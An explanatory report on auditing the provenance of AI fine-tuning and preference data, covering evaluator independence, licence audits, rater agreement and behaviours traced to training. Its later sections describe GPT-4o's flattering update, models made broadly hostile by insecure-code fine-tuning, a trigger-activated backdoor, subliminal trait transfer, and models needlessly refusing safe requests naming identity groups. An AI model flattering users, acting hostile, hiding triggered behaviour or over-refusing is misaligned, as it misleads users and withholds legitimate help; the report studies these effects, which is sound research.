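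But a reviewer may be free to publish its conclusions without being free to publish the evidence for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and describe which important evidence was missing.

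Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that developers wanted more control than this. Two people familiar with the negotiations said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Both companies had publicly promised evaluators independence weeks earlier. According to Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026), Anthropic replied that established evaluators decide what to publish, but that it reviews and approves new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models work. OpenAI replied that it didn't want to approve whole reports and usually just removed confidential details.

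Provenance may be an easier subject for this kind of audit than research speed. An auditor could publish a useful conclusion, such as "No annotator in Kenya earned less than the declared wage", while revealing almost nothing to competitors. The auditor could also confirm that a developer had described its instructions fairly, without the report quoting them. It would be much harder to explain METR's reasons for its view of Anthropic's research without revealing something about that research.

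Reuters reports that the companies discussed barring evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once. This proposed safeguard would make audits of data less effective. An auditor who saw only one of a vendor's clients could not check whether the vendor had sold the same "exclusive" ratings twice or given two clients different accounts of its workers' pay.

Who pays the auditor is another problem. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. An auditor that depends on the developer for its next contract has a reason to be less thorough. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but others can hold them to detailed standards, and nobody has yet agreed on such standards for AI.

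### What an auditor could learn from five records

Suppose Larkfield declares that people made all 184,300 comparisons in its preference data and that no annotator in Kenya earned less than $5 an hour. An auditor gets five kinds of record.

| Record | What the auditor could establish | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor contract | Who agreed to supply what, at what price, and whether the vendor could use subcontractors or AI | Whether the vendor kept to the terms |
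| Payment records | What Larkfield paid the vendor and what the vendor paid each worker | Unpaid hours, and wages at a subcontractor |
| Annotators' instructions | What Larkfield wanted annotators to prefer, and from what date | How annotators understood the instructions, and whether they followed them |
| Random sample of comparisons | Roughly how common a visible problem is | Rare problems, and any that leave no trace in the data |
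| Training log | Which files Larkfield recorded using, and in what order | Any file it left out of the log |

The records are more useful together. If the vendor's payroll shows 15,000 paid hours, annotators spent just under five minutes on each comparison, which is plausible for two long answers. If it shows 1,500 hours, they spent only 29 seconds, and the auditor should suspect that they barely read the answers or that a model made many of the choices. Larkfield's own invoices would not reveal this, so Larkfield has to secure the right to inspect the vendor's payroll when it signs the contract.

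The auditor can use the sample to test whether the payroll and the data match. If it picks 300 comparisons at random and traces every one to a worker on the payroll, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all comparisons lack a matching worker. Up to about 1,800 comparisons could still lack one.

A random sample is much worse at finding a small set of unusual examples. If Larkfield's data contained 69 unusual comparisons, the number of "Hardcoded" examples in Olmo 3's mix, a sample of 300 would have about an 11% chance of including any of them. The auditor should therefore sample each file separately and read the smallest files in full, since a developer may have created them to produce a particular behaviour.

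The training log connects the data to the model. Before training begins, Larkfield could record a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents. The auditor could then confirm that the file it sampled was the file in the log. The auditor would still have to trust Larkfield that the log was complete and that the starting model had not already been trained on undeclared ratings.

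Even all five records together would not prove that people made the choices. An annotator working at home can paste two answers into a chatbot and click on whichever it rates higher. The contract may forbid this, as NVIDIA's rules for HelpSteer3-Preference did, but the rating looks the same as an honest one. The records also can't show whether annotators felt free to refuse upsetting work. The auditor would have to ask them, preferably without the vendor present.

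### Checking a declaration against the finished model

Ideally, regulators could test a declaration without relying on the developer's paperwork. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, criticises the AI Act for resting its most demanding duties on providers' own declarations, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The letter's examples are computing power and test results. Training data are harder to verify, and information about the people behind the data is harder still.

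Membership inference is a technique that tries to work out from a model's behaviour whether a particular example was in its training data. Models tend to predict text they have trained on a little more confidently than new text. But a large model may train on a document only once among trillions of words, and similar documents can produce the same confidence. In a 2024 study of models with known pre-training data, Duan and colleagues found that these tests usually did barely better than guessing.

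Fine-tuning examples are often easier to detect because the datasets are smaller and developers may train on them several times. Pooling evidence across a whole dataset also helps. In tests by Maini and colleagues (2024), pooling identified which datasets a model had trained on, with no false alarms, but it required similar data that the model had definitely not seen. A vendor could prepare for such a test by holding back some of the examples it writes.

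Preference data are harder to test for because developers rarely release their reward models. An outsider would have to look for traces of the comparisons in a chatbot that learned only from the reward model's scores. Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on pairs of answers, which leaves more traces to detect.

Distillation is the most promising exception. A developer can watermark its model's answers by slightly favouring certain words in a pattern that readers won't notice. Sander and colleagues (2024) found that they could detect traces of this pattern with high confidence in a model trained on watermarked answers, even when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark. This could expose a company that secretly trained on a competitor's answers, if the competitor had watermarked them. Watermarking would do little to detect AI feedback, because a choice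 between two answers contains no text to mark.

Another approach is to make the developer prove what it did during training. In a 2021 scheme called proof-of-learning, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the data used between them. A verifier repeats a few stretches of training and checks that the results match within a tolerance, which is needed because chips round numbers differently. In 2023, Fang and colleagues showed that someone could forge records that pass this check.

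Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a stronger check in the same year. Models do unusually well on examples they have just seen, so a verifier can test whether each saved copy of the model has this temporary advantage on the data it was supposedly just trained on. In their experiments, this and their other checks caught every attack known from earlier work on proof-of-learning. However, the verifier needs the saved copies and the data, so the method suits a trusted auditor better than the public.

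Cryptography could in principle remove the need for trust. Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) built a system that proves a model was trained correctly on a fixed dataset without revealing the model or the dataset. For an image classifier with 10 million parameters, proving a single training step took about 15 minutes, though anyone could check the proof in a fraction of a second. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, one step for a 70-billion-parameter language model would take about 73 days. Newer systems are presumably faster, but they would have to be many thousands of times faster to be practical.

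All of these proofs link a file to a model. Even a perfect proof of training would confirm only that Larkfield had trained on a particular file of 184,300 comparisons. It would not show whether nurses in Kenya or a chatbot had made them, or anything about consent or pay. To connect the file to people, vendors could digitally sign each delivery together with a list of each worker's number, hours and wages. A vendor could still lie, but the false list would have to match its payroll, and any worker who saw their own entry could contradict it.

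## Audits of open fine-tuning and preference datasets

Anyone can download and read an open dataset, so auditors don't need a court order or the developer's permission. Open data therefore shows the most that disclosure can reveal. A short public summary of closed data won't answer provenance questions that auditors can't answer even with open data. A law that requires only descriptions also won't reveal faults that can be found only by reading the examples.

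### Tracing the licences of 1,858 datasets

The best-known audit comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers and legal experts. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examines 44 popular collections, which contain 1,858 datasets for fine-tuning and preference training. *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and Chen, 2024) is the journal version.

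For each dataset, an annotator gathered every licence mentioned in the original paper or on GitHub, Hugging Face or Papers with Code (a site that linked papers to their data). The annotator then looked for a licence the creators had given to the data, not the accompanying code, and recorded whether it allowed commercial use. If several licences applied, the strictest counted. The team also read about 500 papers to find where the text originally came from.

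The three websites gave no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. Tracing the licences reduced that to 31%. The counts for Hugging Face show that a developer who trusted its labels would have got some licences wrong.

| Terms the auditors found | Label: commercial use allowed | Label: non-commercial or academic only | No label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use allowed | 176 | 3 | 677 | 856 |
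| Non-commercial or academic only | 122 | 93 | 217 | 432 |
| No licence found | 164 | 11 | 395 | 570 |

On Hugging Face, 300 of the 569 datasets with a licence label (53%) were labelled with the wrong category. Those 300 were 16% of all the datasets. MIT News' *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models* reports that about half of the datasets had licensing information with errors, which is roughly true only of those with a label. Still, a company that used only the 462 datasets labelled for commercial use would have included 122 whose creators had forbidden it. Mahari and colleagues think contributors often mistook the code's licence for the data's.

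The auditors found all this in documents, without needing the training examples, so an accurate provenance statement would have been enough. But Hugging Face's labels are a simple kind of provenance statement, and a law that let developers copy them would spread their errors. The law should ask for a link to the creator's own terms instead.

### Which models and which countries

OpenAI's terms of use accounted for 12.3% of the licences in the audit. The terms are a contract, not a licence, and may not bind someone who downloads the data from a third party. Mahari and colleagues counted them as a non-commercial restriction because they forbid using the output to build competing models. Models generated 45.5% of the datasets with non-commercial or academic-only terms and about 13% of the others, which together make up roughly a fifth of the whole collection.

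*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) extended the audit to 3,717 text datasets. Of these, 25% had a non-commercial licence, but 99.8% of the text, measured in tokens, carried a non-commercial restriction from at least one of its sources. A few very large collections can account for most of the tokens, so the second figure does not show that most datasets carry such restrictions. In the 2023 audit, one multilingual collection, xP3x, held about 95% of the examples.

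The extension also counted which models had generated the synthetic datasets. ChatGPT with no version given was the most common, at 15.0%, followed by GPT-4 at 14.4%. OpenAI has changed the model behind ChatGPT many times, and reading the examples won't reliably show which version generated them. A brief note of the version in the creator's records would be more useful here than access to the data.

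Datasets created by North American and European organisations account for 93% of the text tokens, and those created by African and South American organisations for less than 0.2%. Longpre and colleagues found no significant improvement in the balance between countries since 2013. Mahari told MIT News that a Turkish dataset created mostly by people in the US and China might lack anything culturally significant to Turkey.

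However, "creator" here means the organisation that released the dataset, and its country is where it has its headquarters. OpenAI counts as American even though many of InstructGPT's contractors lived in Southeast Asia. The audit therefore can't show where annotators worked, and since the examples themselves rarely contain that information, someone has to disclose it.

### What has happened since

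In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.2 billion model downloads from Hugging Face. The share of downloads that went to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025, partly because people moved from small models that classify text to large generative ones.

Licensing doesn't seem to have improved much either. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked 1,015 datasets labelled with a permissive licence, one that allows almost any use as long as the licence text and copyright notice stay attached. Only 3.5% included the full licence text. This is less serious than a wrong label, and the creators could fix it in minutes, but until they do, a cautious company can't be sure what it may do with the data. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to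 GitHub*, also found that 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application dropped restrictive terms.

Tracing has become much easier, though. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to read each dataset's documentation, identify its sources, and then repeat the process for those sources. People checked the uncertain cases. Starting from 83 popular post-training datasets, the agents found 430 datasets with 971 links between them.

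Nearly half of the examples in open-instruct-v1 were duplicates, because it had taken in the same source by more than one route. Caco-1.3M contained 38% of the questions in Omni-Math, a mathematics test. Its creators had not included the test directly but had inherited the questions from other datasets. A model trained on Caco-1.3M could therefore get an inflated score on Omni-Math.

A list of each dataset's immediate sources would have been enough to raise both suspicions, if the creators of those sources had also published lists. Measuring the overlap required the text itself, because Li and colleagues counted duplicates by matching whole examples exactly, which nobody can do from a summary.

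### What is in Helpful and Harmless

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, released in 2022, contains about 161,000 comparisons between two replies from a language model. For the helpful part, crowdworkers asked the model for advice or assistance and chose the more helpful reply. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and picked the more harmful reply, so the other became the preferred one. Anthropic left "harmful" undefined to get more varied data.

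Developers have used the dataset to train more than 200 models, according to Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*. They read 4,200 of the preferred replies in the harmless part, about a tenth of them, and sorted them into three groups:

- 11.8% were acceptable: the model refused or explained why the request was harmful.
- 44.5% were unhelpful: the model wrote nonsense, repeated the question or did not understand it.
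- 43.7% were harmful, and had presumably won only because the alternative was worse.

The crowdworkers did what Anthropic asked, so the harmful replies are not labelling errors. But a developer who assumed that "harmless" described the preferred replies would be badly mistaken. Only one person classified each reply, so a second reader might change the percentages slightly.

Chehbouni and colleagues then trained three small, older models on the data. GPT-2 Large, trained only on the helpful part, almost never refused a request. Trained on the full dataset, it refused 61% of unsafe requests but also 34% of safe ones. It was especially likely to refuse safe questions that mentioned certain groups. It refused 92% of those that mentioned "African American", compared with 30% of those that mentioned "young". Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmless part of the dataset,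 so the models may have learned to associate them with danger.

To test this, the team removed every prompt that mentioned an identity group and retrained the models. Refusals of safe requests fell from 34% to 23% for GPT-2 and from 26% to 21% for OPT, but rose slightly for Pythia, from 16% to 17%. The imbalance seems to explain some of the needless refusals, but not most. The team detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they may also have counted some confused replies as refusals.

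A good provenance statement would have mentioned that annotators were given no definition of harm, were told to provoke the model and could choose between only two replies. An experienced reader could have guessed from this that many of the preferred replies would be poor, but would have needed the data to find the proportions or the imbalance in identity terms.

Even specialists can overlook a warning that a developer has disclosed. Anthropic had published the method and mentioned a possible trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness as a limitation. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite Anthropic's. Half mentioned the trade-off, but generally as an unavoidable consequence of safety rather than a possible result of poor data.

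### How many of the labels are wrong?

Two 2026 studies give very different answers for the Helpful and Harmless dataset. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an automated search for comparisons that contradict similar ones. The search flagged the most suspicious 5.3% of the dataset. A language model then checked each flagged comparison against its most contradictory neighbour and confirmed a contradiction in 41% of cases. This process identified 3,873 flawed records, about 2.4% of the dataset, including some in which the crowdworker had preferred a harmful instruction to a safe refusal. The search looked only at extreme cases, so the true figure is probably higher.

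Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels that look implausible given the rest of the data. It flagged 39% of the labels. But they report 321,600 samples, twice the number of comparisons, so they seem to have judged each reply separately. If they labelled every preferred reply good and every rejected one bad, Cleanlab would flag many of the nonsensical and harmful replies that Chehbouni and colleagues found, even where the crowdworker had chosen the better reply.

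Both figures can be right because they measure different things. A law requiring developers to publish an "error rate" would have to specify how to measure it, or the numbers would be useless for comparing companies.

### When two raters disagree

Many developers report how often their annotators agree. For InstructGPT the rate was about 73%, which is less impressive than it sounds because two raters choosing at random would still agree on about 100 of 200 pairs of answers.

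| | Rater B prefers the first answer | Rater B prefers the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A prefers the first answer | 73 | 27 |
| Rater A prefers the second answer | 27 | 73 |

They agree on 146 of the 200 pairs, or 73%. But each rater chose the first answer half the time, so two people tossing coins would have agreed on about 50%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

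$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.73 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.46$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The same 73% agreement can give a much lower kappa if one option is more common. If both raters call 80% of answers safe, they will agree 68% of the time by chance, and kappa falls to 0.16. A developer that discloses raw agreement should therefore disclose how often annotators chose each option.

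The number of raters per comparison also affects how accurate the labels are. If every pair has a correct answer, and raters make mistakes independently and equally often, then 73% agreement implies that each rater is right about 84% of the time. A single rater would get about 16% of the comparisons wrong, and a majority vote of three only about 7%. OpenAI used one rater for most of InstructGPT's comparisons, while NVIDIA used three to five for HelpSteer3-Preference. A provenance statement could easily include the number of raters, which would be of little use to a competitor.

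Raters often disagree because they want different things, and there is no correct answer. PRISM, a dataset that Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, links each rating to a survey of the person who gave it, so researchers can study these differences. About 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models and scored their replies. Kirk and colleagues found that the ranking of the models depended on which participants they included. A list of raters' countries would show whose opinions were missing from a dataset, but measuring the effect of that gap requires the individual ratings.

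Raters may also contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without having a real opinion, as survey researchers have known since the 1960s. They looked for inconsistent raters in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a set of harm ratings. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing the same number of raters at random would also have flipped some close verdicts. A consistent rater can still misunderstand the task, for example by always taking "helpful" to mean "informative".

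Ghafouri and colleagues recommend building such checks into datasets, for example by asking the same question twice in different sessions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a related audit of whether a rater's judgements change with working conditions, though it does not yet establish how large the effect is. Both checks need records of which ratings came from the same person. The open Helpful and Harmless dataset contains only the pairs of conversations, so outsiders can't run these checks on it.

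### Does the source predict quality?

A short provenance statement would be very valuable if people could judge a dataset's quality from its source. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab on five preference datasets, which allows a rough test of whether they can.

| Dataset | Source of the judgements | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | Hired annotators | 3.6% |
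| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 6.1% |
| Helpful and Harmless | Crowdworkers | 39.0% |
| SHP | Votes by Reddit users | 47.8% |

Pan and colleagues describe HelpSteer, Helpful and Harmless, and SHP simply as "human", yet the share flagged in them ranges from 3.6% to 47.8%. The share for GPT-4's ratings falls inside that range. Knowing only whether people or a model made the judgements would therefore be almost no help. The more specific descriptions look more informative, but five datasets on different tasks can't establish a pattern.

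A low share can also be misleading. If a model always prefers longer answers, its judgements will be consistent, and a tool that looks for inconsistency will find little wrong. In 2023 the data company Argilla noticed that some very poor answers in UltraFeedback had an overall score of 10 out of 10, and the dataset's creators corrected the scores. No description of the data's source would have revealed this fault, since "Rated by GPT-4" was accurate both before and after the correction.

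Experiments that hold the source constant are more convincing. For the *LIMA* paper, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained one model on 2,000 answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange that had been filtered for quality, and another on 2,000 unfiltered answers from the same site. The model trained on filtered answers gave better responses. Chen and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT score the 52,000 examples in Alpaca, all generated by the same OpenAI model, and kept about 9,000. A model trained on those outperformed one trained on the full set. In both cases, a statement naming the source would have been the same for the better and the worse data.

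Careful selection can also make up for a small dataset. LIMA used only 1,000 examples, most of them chosen from websites and some written by the researchers. People generally preferred its answers to those of a model of the same size trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples. However, both studies mainly tested general chat, not skills such as long reasoning.

AI feedback can also match human feedback. Lee and colleagues (2023) trained models with each kind and found that people liked the resulting summaries about equally. In dialogue, evaluators judged 88% of replies harmless after training with AI feedback, compared with 76% after human feedback. But the human feedback came from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dataset, where crowdworkers had no definition of harm and often had to choose between two bad replies. AI feedback might not have done better than feedback from well-instructed specialists.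 Miranda and colleagues (2024) got better reward models by sending some comparisons to people and the rest to an AI than by relying on either alone.

Naming the source still shows whose terms of use apply, and it can alert buyers to a known bias, such as GPT-4's preference for its own answers. Buyers would learn more about quality from how the developer selected the data, how many people judged each comparison and what share the developer discarded. NVIDIA published its exact rule for discarding comparisons, but a company that did not want to do so could still publish the share it discarded.

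## Model behaviour traced to post-training data

Auditors of open datasets look for faults in the data, while developers often start with a finished model that behaves strangely and trace the behaviour back to its training. OpenAI has published two investigations of this kind, and researchers have deliberately produced two stranger faults in experiments. An accurate statement of where the data came from would rarely have been enough to predict what went wrong.

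### The flattering update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company realised by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

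OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Users' ratings probably increased the flattery, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers, but OpenAI did not estimate how much each change contributed.

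The weight of a signal can matter more than its source, as an invented example shows. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66 if users' ratings make up 20% of the total, but the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64 if they make up 40%.

Hardly anyone would have foreseen the problem from a form that listed "user ratings" as a source. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the update, describes these ratings as a normal part of how the company shapes its models, so the entry might have looked the same before the April update. A specialist might have been suspicious, because Sharma and colleagues had found in 2023 that people sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. But the specialist would also have needed to know that OpenAI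 had just given users' ratings a larger role.

OpenAI knew where its data came from and released the update anyway. None of its pre-release tests specifically measured flattery. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a small user trial went well. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs up and thumbs down, so the trial had the same bias as the new training signal. An auditor who knew how OpenAI used the ratings could have pointed this out without reading any of them.

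The EU's public summary, with its six-monthly updates, would have come too late for a version of GPT-4o that lasted about four days. A release note would have been more useful, and OpenAI admits that it didn't describe the changes in enough detail in its notes. If OpenAI had added one sentence explaining that users' ratings now had more influence on training, outside researchers would have known what to test, and competitors would have learned very little. OpenAI noticed the model's flattery within days anyway, so the main benefit would have been to help outsiders find the cause.

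### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April, describes a more harmless habit in the company's models. It reports that after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not find this especially alarming until references to the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4.

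An optional personality called "Nerdy", whose instructions asked for playful language, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Its responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as ChatGPT's other responses.

OpenAI used its coding tool, Codex, to compare answers to the same problems with and without mentions of goblins or gremlins. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers with these mentions in 76.2% of the datasets examined. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions grew by nearly the same proportion when the instructions were absent.

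The habit likely spread for two reasons. A model can carry a rewarded habit into other situations, and OpenAI also reused models' answers as fine-tuning data, so a habit from one round of training could become an example in the next. When the company searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

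OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI instructed it not to mention them in Codex unless they were relevant. The public learned of this instruction first, from files OpenAI had posted in Codex's open-source code, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

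Nobody could have predicted the original habit from a list of data sources, because it began with a reward that OpenAI had designed itself. But OpenAI's EU summary lists GPT-5.4 as a source of synthetic data for GPT-5.5, which would have given anyone who had noticed GPT-5.4's goblins a reason to look for them in GPT-5.5. OpenAI published that summary months after releasing GPT-5.5, when it had already explained the goblins.

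A record of the source model is also useful after someone discovers a fault. A company that had trained its own model on GPT-5.4's answers could have read OpenAI's explanation and searched its training data for the same words, if it had recorded which version it used. Carmakers use serial numbers in a similar way to recall faulty parts.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

Betley and colleagues (2025) produced a much more serious fault by fine-tuning GPT-4o on a small dataset of 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. When they asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, some of its answers praised dictators or recommended crimes (recounted in Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

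Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, how well it fitted human values) and for coherence. The team counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude nonsense, at least 50 for coherence. Misaligned answers made up 20% of replies to eight questions the team had selected, but 6% of replies to 48 questions it had fixed in advance.

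The team also ran two controls, fine-tuning on secure code and on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither produced the hostile answers. "Python requests with sample answers" would accurately describe all three datasets. The educational result may not hold for every model, however. In Nadaf's tests on a smaller Qwen model, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after fine-tuning on ordinary insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational version.

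Testing the finished model can also miss the problem. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular trigger, and the hostile answers appeared only with the trigger. A tester who didn't know about the trigger would probably have thought the model was safe.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found that the effect isn't limited to code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Models trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, while those trained on correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, one model suggested a bank robbery when asked for ways to make money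 quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

GPT-4o wrote both the safe and the harmful datasets in this experiment. A developer could truthfully fill in a synthetic-data field the same way for both. To tell them apart, a reader would need to know what instructions GPT-4o had received, or whether anyone had checked its answers.

Even a small sample of the data would be more informative. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and subtly wrong health advice, mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the answers were wrong. If a quarter of a dataset is wrong, a random sample of 20 examples has a 99.7% chance of including at least one wrong answer. The auditor would still have to recognise it, and would probably need to hire a doctor to spot subtly wrong medical advice.

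It's unclear how often ordinary mistakes in purchased data would cause broad misalignment. With natural human-written data, Wang and colleagues found it only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. They needed 200 or fewer good examples to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. But they also produced broad misalignment through reinforcement learning, by rewarding wrong answers, so fine-tuning examples aren't the only data that matter. A reward model trained on careless ratings might pose a similar risk, although their experiment used AI graders told to reward errors.

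### Why would bad code make a model hostile?

The best-known explanation is that models learn many kinds of character from pre-training text, including villains and people who give sarcastic advice. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the internal patterns associated with these characters, along with anything else that makes such answers more likely. The patterns affect the model's answers on every subject, so the hostility appears outside the subject of the fine-tuning data too. Wang and colleagues found one such pattern, which they call a "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

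Later experiments support parts of this account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues searched a million web documents for text related to similar features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Nadaf removed a set of persona patterns throughout fine-tuning, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. But this also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, and Nadaf tested only one model.

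*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explanations of emergent misalignment that treat models like people, and argues for studying how the training data relate to what the model has already learned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as still contested, and notes that measured rates of misalignment can change substantially with the choice of judge or threshold.

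If the persona explanation is right, the fault depends on the pre-training text as well as the fine-tuning examples. A small company that adapts someone else's model could then document its own data perfectly and still be unable to predict the result without information from the original developer.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Sometimes even reading all the data isn't enough. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered that a "student" model can acquire a trait from a "teacher" model through text that seems to have nothing to do with it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment step by step:

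1. Researchers instruct the teacher to be obsessed with cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune the student on the remaining replies, without showing it the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often says "cat". Cloud and colleagues also transmitted misalignment like this, using a teacher that they had fine-tuned on insecure code.

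The strength of the effect depends heavily on the training method. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a student trained on about 25,800 number sequences named the cat only 3% of the time when the researchers adjusted all of its weights. The figure was 87% when they trained only a very small add-on to the model, using a common method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) that needs less compute.

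Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning was a fragile side effect of LoRA. It disappeared when they trained the whole model, and it usually weakened or vanished when the model's standing instructions changed between training and testing. Feng and colleagues dispute this because they found that training the whole model can also transmit the trait, although it takes far more data. The effect seems real but unreliable, and neither experiment measures how common it is in commercial training.

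A simplified calculation suggests why a shared base model helps. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher's trait comes from a small change to them, $\delta$. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\delta$, where $J$ describes how the output changes with the weights. One small training step of size $\eta$ that makes the student's output more like the teacher's changes the student's weights by

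$$\Delta\theta = \eta J^{\top}J\delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta\cdot\Delta\theta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The result can't be negative, so this step never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's trait, whether the input is about cats or numbers. With a different base model, the same change in weights would have a different effect and the guarantee would no longer hold.

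In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the base model matters, using the small open models Pythia and OLMo. They compared each student with controls that had learned from a teacher without the trait. The last column of the table counts only the students that were more likely than every control to name the target animal.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in probability among them |
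|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pre-training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits can pass between unrelated models, but usually weakly. Related models may be sold under different names. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compared two versions of Olmo 3 and found that the internal direction associated with a trait in one version also partly explained the other's number sequences. This did not happen between different model families.

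### What the name of the model adds

Subliminal learning is the best argument for disclosing which model generated the data. A list of numbers looks the same whether or not the model that produced it (the teacher) had an unwanted trait. If the developer names the teacher, an auditor can check whether it shares a base with the model trained on its output (the student), and test the student for the teacher's known faults. Screening the text isn't a complete substitute, since *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) found that harmful training data can pass it.

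The teacher model's name alone would still leave out important information. In the cat experiment, the teacher was an ordinary model given an unusual instruction, so its name would not have shown any connection to cats. A useful record would also include the model's version, its base model, any further fine-tuning, and the instructions used to generate the data. The instructions may be a trade secret, but the base model's name will usually be much less sensitive.

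The greatest risk may come from a developer's own models, because these are the most likely to share a base with the new model. Outsiders often know least about them, since several EU summaries leave internal models unnamed. The developer could disclose whether the teacher and student share a base, since an internal codename would mean little to the public.

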